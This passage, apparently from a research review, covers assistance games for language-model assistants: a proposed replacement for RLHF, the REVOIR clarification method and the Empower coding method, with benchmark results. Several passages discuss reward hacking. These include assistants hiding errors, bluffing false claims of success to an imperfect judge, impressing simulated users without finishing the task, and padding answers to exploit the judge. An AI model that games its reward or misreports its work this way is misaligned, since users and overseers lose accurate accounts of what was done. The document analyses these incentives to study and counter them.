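Milli and Dragan also used data from sixty people who had walked through small grids where some tile colours lost them points. Some participants only tried to score well, while others knew that a learner would see their route. The robots had to infer which colours were dangerous. Even with people who were trying to teach, the pragmatic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, though the difference was not significant. It did not help to estimate how pedagogic each person was. In the 2018 recipe experiment, participants did better with the CIRL robot, so the evidence from people is mixed.

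Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control even if its model of them is wrong. This is true in the block game, where the literal robot never builds the wide shape when b is 0.2, but a user of the pragmatic robot can get either shape once she discovers the rule. Whether this control is worth the lower average until then depends on how quickly people learn such rules. Nobody has tested the method with real users.

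Neither method has been tried on a problem with very many goals. The running time of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' algorithms grows only polynomially with the number of goals, but they would still be far too slow for the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses that Laidlaw and colleagues estimated for their building game. The one-round method also needs at least one separate action for every goal, and a player in that game has only about 20,000 actions. Someone talking to a language model can choose from vastly more messages, which would ease this limit, but the method would still have to go through everything she might want.

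## Assistance games for language-model assistants, 2025 to 2026

People ask language models for far more things than anyone could list, and there is no exact score for a good conversation. An assistance game for such a model therefore needs substitutes for the building game's set of goals, human model and reward. Laidlaw and colleagues suggested substitutes for all three as future work at the end of the AssistanceZero paper.

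### A recipe to replace RLHF

Their recipe concerns post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into an assistant. Developers usually do this with supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues would replace RLHF with an assistance game that has these parts:

- The actions are messages. The user and the assistant take turns until the user ends the conversation, and the state is everything they have written so far.
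- The goal is a description of a task in ordinary language, drawn from a large collection. The assistant never sees it.
- The human model is a language model prompted to act as a person with that task, perhaps after fine-tuning on real chats.
- The reward comes from another language model, which knows the task and judges whether the conversation has completed it.

For a coding assistant, the hidden goal could instead be a set of tests that the finished program has to pass, and running the tests would give the reward.

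Scoring the assistant at the end of the conversation should reward clarifying questions. Suppose a request fits two tasks equally well, and each extra exchange lowers the final score by 5%. Guessing then scores 0.5 on average, while asking first scores 0.95. In RLHF, raters usually compare single replies, and they may well prefer a finished piece of work to a question. The tasks do have to be complicated enough that the simulated user can't explain everything in her opening message, because otherwise the assistant has nothing to ask.

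The recipe should also weaken the incentive that Lang and colleagues found in RLHF for assistants to hide errors. An assistant that convinces the simulated user that a broken program works still gets a low score if the judge notices. Hidden tests also give the assistant a reason to look for bugs that the user would miss.

How much this helps depends on the judge. The simulated user knows the task too, so a judge that reads the same conversation will catch what she missed only if it checks more carefully. Hidden tests have an advantage because they run the program. A judge that makes mistakes still rewards bluffing. If it accepts 10% of false claims of success, an assistant that has failed scores 0 for admitting it and 0.1 on average for claiming success. To make admitting failure the better choice, the designer would have to subtract points for each false claim the judge detects. In this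 example, a penalty of just over 0.11 would be enough.

The simulated users may also be unrealistic. A language model playing a user can give clear explanations and answer any number of questions, so an assistant trained with such users would probably ask real people too many questions. The recipe also fixes the task before the conversation starts, but someone who wants help with a wedding speech may only find out what she wants by reading a draft.

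*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes an experiment with several of these parts. It trains an assistant by reinforcement learning over whole conversations with simulated users, and compares a simulator that is only prompted with one trained for the purpose. Unlike the recipe, it rewards the assistant for its average rating per turn, which comes from either a judge model that reads the conversation so far or the simulated user. When the simulated user gives the rating, an assistant can still score well by impressing her without completing her task, which is the problem the recipe was meant to avoid.

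### Deciding whether to ask

An assistant can also use the theory without any training. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, who are based mainly in Singapore, released *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* in September 2026. The paper describes REVOIR, a method that makes an existing language model decide at each turn whether to ask a question or continue with the task.

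They begin by defining a "conversational assistance game":

- The state combines the outside world, such as a kitchen or a codebase, with the conversation so far.
- Each player can act on the world or send a message. Messages include requests, questions, answers, corrections and a message that ends the conversation.
- The goal θ is the user's intent, written in ordinary language.
- The shared reward is G(s, θ) − C. G measures how well the final result fits her intent, and C covers her effort in reading and writing messages and the harm from wrong actions. She can set these costs herself.

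The players take turns, and the user goes first. In one version of the game, the assistant's answer ends the conversation. In the other, the user can accept the answer or correct it.

As in AssistanceZero, fixing a model of the user turns the game into a planning problem for one agent. The search methods for such problems cannot handle every possible sentence, so REVOIR looks only one exchange ahead. For ambiguous questions, it works as follows:

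1. The language model proposes up to five readings of the request and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR rescales the scores to sum to one and treats them as probabilities.
2. The model drafts five possible questions. For each question and each reading, it plays a user who has that reading in mind and predicts her reply. This is REVOIR's internal user model.
3. REVOIR works out how each predicted reply would change the probabilities, and estimates how good its answer would then be.
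4. It compares the best question with answering at once, and asks only if the question is worth more.

The researchers ask the model for scores in words rather than using the probabilities it assigns to text, because typos and text length affect those probabilities.

If the answer ends the conversation, the two values are

V(act) = Σ wₙ · G(answer, θₙ) − cost of the answer,

V(ask) = expected V(act) after her reply − cost of the question and the reply,

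where wₙ is the probability of reading n. If she can correct the answer, V(act) also includes the chance of a correction multiplied by the value of a second attempt, less the cost of the correction. REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the probability of the likeliest reading.

One question in the benchmark is who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several versions. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the user means the 1947 film and a 30% chance that she means the 1994 remake. An answer about the right film is worth 0.9 and one about the wrong film 0. Asking which film she means and reading her reply subtracts 0.1 from the total, and a correction subtracts 0.05.

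| | Answer now | Ask first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer ends the conversation | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80 | Ask |
| She can correct the answer | 0.63 + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.05) = 0.885 | 0.80 | Answer |

When the user can correct the assistant, a question wastes her time in the 70% of cases where the first guess is right. But if acting on the wrong reading also does damage h that a correction cannot undo, answering now is worth 0.885 − 0.3h, so asking is better once h exceeds about 0.28. The off-switch game has the same structure, except that here the user's reply tells the assistant which action to take, and the assistant still makes the decision.

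A common alternative to REVOIR is to ask whichever question most reduces uncertainty. Suppose a user asks who played Santa in a film, and she might mean either the black-and-white original or a colourised copy. Asking which one she means would settle the matter, but the same actor played Santa in both, so her reply could not improve the answer. REVOIR therefore gives the question no value, while a method that maximises information gain might still ask it.

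Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also prove a version of I. J. Good's result that free information never hurts, for an assistant that picks the best answer from a fixed list. A language model has to write its answers, and it may write a bad one even when it knows what the user means. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, and each draft has an 80% chance of coming within 0.05 of the best possible answer. If the assistant writes only one draft, as REVOIR does in the question-answering experiments, the user's reply must raise the best possible score by more than 0.24 for the theorem to guarantee that asking a question helps. With three drafts to choose from, a rise of 0.06 is enough.

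### What REVOIR gains

The first benchmark, CondAmbigQA, contains 2,000 ambiguous questions with a list of possible meanings for each. A simulated user is given the right meaning, and a judge model scores the final answer from 0 to 1. The simulated user and the judge use a different underlying model from REVOIR's, so that REVOIR's predictions of the user are not perfect.

They compared REVOIR with several alternatives. ReAct is a standard way of prompting a model to write a line of reasoning before each action. Entropy thresholding uses REVOIR's list of readings but keeps asking until one reading is likely enough. REIGN is a version of REVOIR that maximises information gain. REVOIR and REIGN also take a word budget and are penalised for messages that exceed it. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

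| Method | Score, answer is final | Questions | Score, user can correct | Questions and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 | 0 |
| Entropy thresholding | 0.522 | 3.9 | 0.541 | 11.9 |
| ReAct | 0.541 | 3.8 | 0.568 | 5.1 |
| REIGN, smallest word budget | 0.526 | 2.0 | 0.560 | 3.6 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 0.537 | 1.9 | 0.564 | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, best-scoring budget | 0.553 | 5.6 | 0.569 | 3.6 |
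| Knows the correct answer | 0.619 | 0 | 0.619 | 0 |

With this model, REVOIR's main advantage is that it asks fewer questions. On its smallest budget, it scores about the same as ReAct with half as many questions, but generates and reads about four times as much text. When the answer is final, taking the best of 20 ReAct samples scores 0.564, higher than any REVOIR setting, but uses more than three times as much text as REVOIR's largest budget. With a penalty of more than 0.008 per question, REVOIR scores higher than every other method when the answer is final. With GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, REVOIR also scores higher than every form of ReAct.

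REVOIR also asked fewer questions when the user could correct its answer, as the theory predicts. On its smallest budget, it asked 1.0 questions in that case and 1.9 when its answer was final. ReAct asked more questions when the user could correct it, 4.5 instead of 3.8, although it was told in its prompt that it could answer early and learn from corrections.

In the second benchmark, ADAPT, the assistant cooks breakfast in a simulated kitchen for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of the user's preferences that the result satisfies. The table shows results with Llama-3.1-70B for users who were not included in the fine-tuned assistant's training.

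| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask (ReflectionDPO) | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, guesses whole lists of preferences | 33.0% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, tracks each preference separately | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| The same, with other users' preferences as examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

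At its best, REVOIR scored 13 percentage points higher than the fine-tuned assistant while asking a fifth as many questions. The abstract gives a range of 13 to 15 points, but the 15-point figure comes from users whose own preferences were among the examples in REVOIR's prompt.

Much of the gain comes from how the assistant represents what it knows about the user, not just from how it weighs questions against actions. Two versions use the same rule for when to ask, but without examples, the one that guesses whole lists of preferences does no better than ReAct, while the one that gives each preference its own probability nearly matches an assistant that asks 22 questions.

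Because REVOIR looks only one exchange ahead, it assigns no value to either of two questions whose answers are useful only together. It also cannot yet mix questions with actions in the outside world, so in the kitchen it has to ask all its questions before it starts to cook. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge both limits and say the method still needs testing with real users.

### Checking the simulated user and the judge

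Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people to read finished conversations and judge the answers, which gives some evidence about the kind of simulated user and judge that the post-training recipe needs. People and the simulated user agreed on whether the answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 conversations (81%). A simulated user that accepted every answer would have agreed with people slightly more often (83%), because people were satisfied with 74 of the 89 answers. The simulated user accepted seven of the 15 answers that people rejected.

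Some of the disagreements came from mistakes by the people. The simulated user rejected ten answers that they had accepted, and in six of these cases, according to the researchers, the answer looked fine but conflicted with the question's intended meaning. Real users presumably miss such errors too, so a simulated user that always catches them would make RLHF's central weakness hard to study.

The judge was moderately reliable. People compared 96 pairs of answers and saw no difference in 39. In the other 57, the judge's choice matched theirs 72% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

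An assistant could also exploit the judge, which did not deduct points for length or for covering meanings the user did not have in mind, as long as the right one was included. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was free to reason, it scored higher by answering at once than any method that asked questions. Its reply about *Miracle on 34th Street* named actors from five productions. Such a list may suit someone using a search engine, but an assistant trained against this judge would learn to cover every possible meaning instead of asking, which is the opposite of what Laidlaw and colleagues hope for.

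The researchers also tested an inattentive simulated user, who gave replies like "Just go with your best guess" a fifth of the time. REVOIR's internal user model did not account for this, but REVOIR mostly kept its lead. Such replies only waste a turn. The misleading answers that Neth worries about would be a harder test, because they would make the assistant more confident in the wrong reading.

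### Leaving the choices to the user

Assistants can avoid having to guess the user's goal. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (October 2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues train coding assistants to increase the user's "empowerment", her ability to bring about changes. Several of the researchers had earlier trained assistants for a cooking game on the same principle. They describe empowerment methods as a special case of assistance games, in which empowerment stands in for the unknown reward.

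In this setting, a programmer is typing and the assistant suggests what comes next. Her empowerment is the mutual information between the next token (a word or piece of a word) she writes and the text that follows later, which measures how much her choice affects the rest of the program. Typing text that anyone could predict gives her no real influence, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop where she has a choice to make.

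Mutual information is hard to compute, so Ellis and colleagues use an upper bound:

I(next token; later text) ≤ H(next token) ≈ −log p(next token).

H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of her next token given the program so far, and p is the probability that a language model gives to the token she actually wrote. Their method, Empower, takes a finished program, cuts it at a random point, and finds the longest continuation for which

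−log p(continuation) < η.

The assistant then learns to suggest that continuation. Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.40. The first four together have a probability of 0.85, and all five together 0.34. With η at 0.32, the continuation must have a probability of at least about 0.80, so the assistant learns to write four tokens and stop. Training requires only text, without ratings or a simulated user.

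The bound guarantees that predictable text has low empowerment, so the assistant takes little control from the programmer by writing it. But unpredictable text may have low empowerment too. For example, the name of a temporary variable is hard to guess but makes no difference to the program. The rule also ignores how serious a mistake would be. If most programmers would finish a command in a way that deletes a folder, the assistant will suggest that ending. REVOIR would weigh the damage from a mistaken deletion if the user had included it in the costs.

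For training, Ellis and colleagues used 4,138 programming problems with solutions attempted by Gemma-3-27B, so the "human" text came from a language model. They then tested the assistants on 554 other problems. The same model simulated the programmer, who could accept or reject each suggestion and then add up to ten tokens. On average, Empower raised the programmer's success rate by 192% over an assistant fine-tuned on ordinary continuations. With Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, the success rate was more than double that of the strongest alternative. An untrained assistant limited to ten tokens had about as many suggestions accepted with some models, but it led to fewer correct programs, so brevity alone does not explain the gain.

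Eighteen people then took part in a double-blind study. Each worked on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes alone and 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B. One was trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, with suggestions capped at 20 tokens.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
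| Participants who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Average length of a suggestion | 44 characters | 82 characters |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The p-value for the preference for Empower is 0.015, which matches a one-sided test with 14 of 18 people preferring it. The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). Empower made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them at a 31% higher rate (p = 0.0002), though they still rejected more than nine in ten of them. Because Empower made fewer suggestions, each person accepted about 17 from it and about 21 from the other assistant. The benefit was therefore mostly fewer interruptions and less text to clean up, which people evidently valued.

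The study used a much looser threshold than the main simulations. After a pilot, Ellis and colleagues chose η = 4, which allows continuations with a probability as low as 6%, so the setting that people liked did not limit the assistant to obvious completions. The study also did not test an assistant that tries to infer the user's goal. All the problems came from competitive programming, where the task is stated in full, and such an assistant would have more to offer on a project where the user's wishes are unclear.

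### A commercial demonstration and a related method

*Introducing CodeAssist*, an announcement from Gensyn, the company behind the Minecraft demonstration BlockAssist, presents a coding assistant as an early application of assistance games to professional work. Gensyn says CodeAssist runs on the user's computer and combines two models. A fixed language model writes the code, while a smaller model learns when to step in and what kind of help to give. After each session, the smaller model trains on which lines the user kept, corrected or deleted. The announcement gives no measurements of whether this helps.

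CodeAssist is also a doubtful example of an assistance game. According to Gensyn's *Using CodeAssist*, the model examines everything the user did and "trains in an attempt to emulate *you*". An assistant in an assistance game would instead do whatever best complements the user's work. In the building game, assistants that only imitated people saved the player almost no work. CodeAssist also types directly into the user's file without asking. Gensyn no longer actively maintains CodeAssist or BlockAssist.

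*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the recipe in one way, because it trains a language model on simulated conversations of several turns. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues nevertheless list it separately from work that builds on assistance games, and group it with methods that fine-tune a model to ask questions by rewarding the quality of its later responses. These methods share the recipe's main practical idea, that a reply should be rewarded for its effect on the rest of the conversation, but they do not need an explicit hidden goal or an estimate of how likely each goal is.

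### The case for and against replacing RLHF

None of the systems with reported gains tests the recipe itself, since REVOIR involves no training and Empower learns from finished programs instead of conversations. The systems do provide some support for the diagnosis behind the recipe. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer, it asked very few questions, and its answers did not consistently improve. They think the model used the extra reasoning to compose its answer rather than to check whether it had understood the request. This is consistent with Laidlaw and colleagues' argument that training rewarded good single replies, but the experiment did not compare models with different training.

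However, Shani and colleagues' version of RLHF for whole conversations would also reward a useful question. Ellis and colleagues describe learning from preferences as a special case of an assistance game, in which the human acts only to give the assistant information about the reward. On that view, the recipe mainly makes the user a player in the game and replaces the rater with a model that has access to the task.

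The models that play the user and the judge would probably be chat models that had themselves been trained with RLHF, so they would have the faults of that training. An assistant trained this way might learn to give answers that another model rates highly. Hidden tests avoid this problem for code, where a program can check the result, but most of what people ask for has no such test.

Developers also ask RLHF raters to consider whether an answer is harmless, not just whether it is useful. In an assistance game with one user, the assistant shares that user's goal, so if she wants fake reviews for her restaurant, it gets full reward for writing them. A designer could tell the judge to give no credit for harmful tasks, but someone would still have to decide what counts as harmful and train the judge to recognise it. Developers now rely on RLHF for much of that work.
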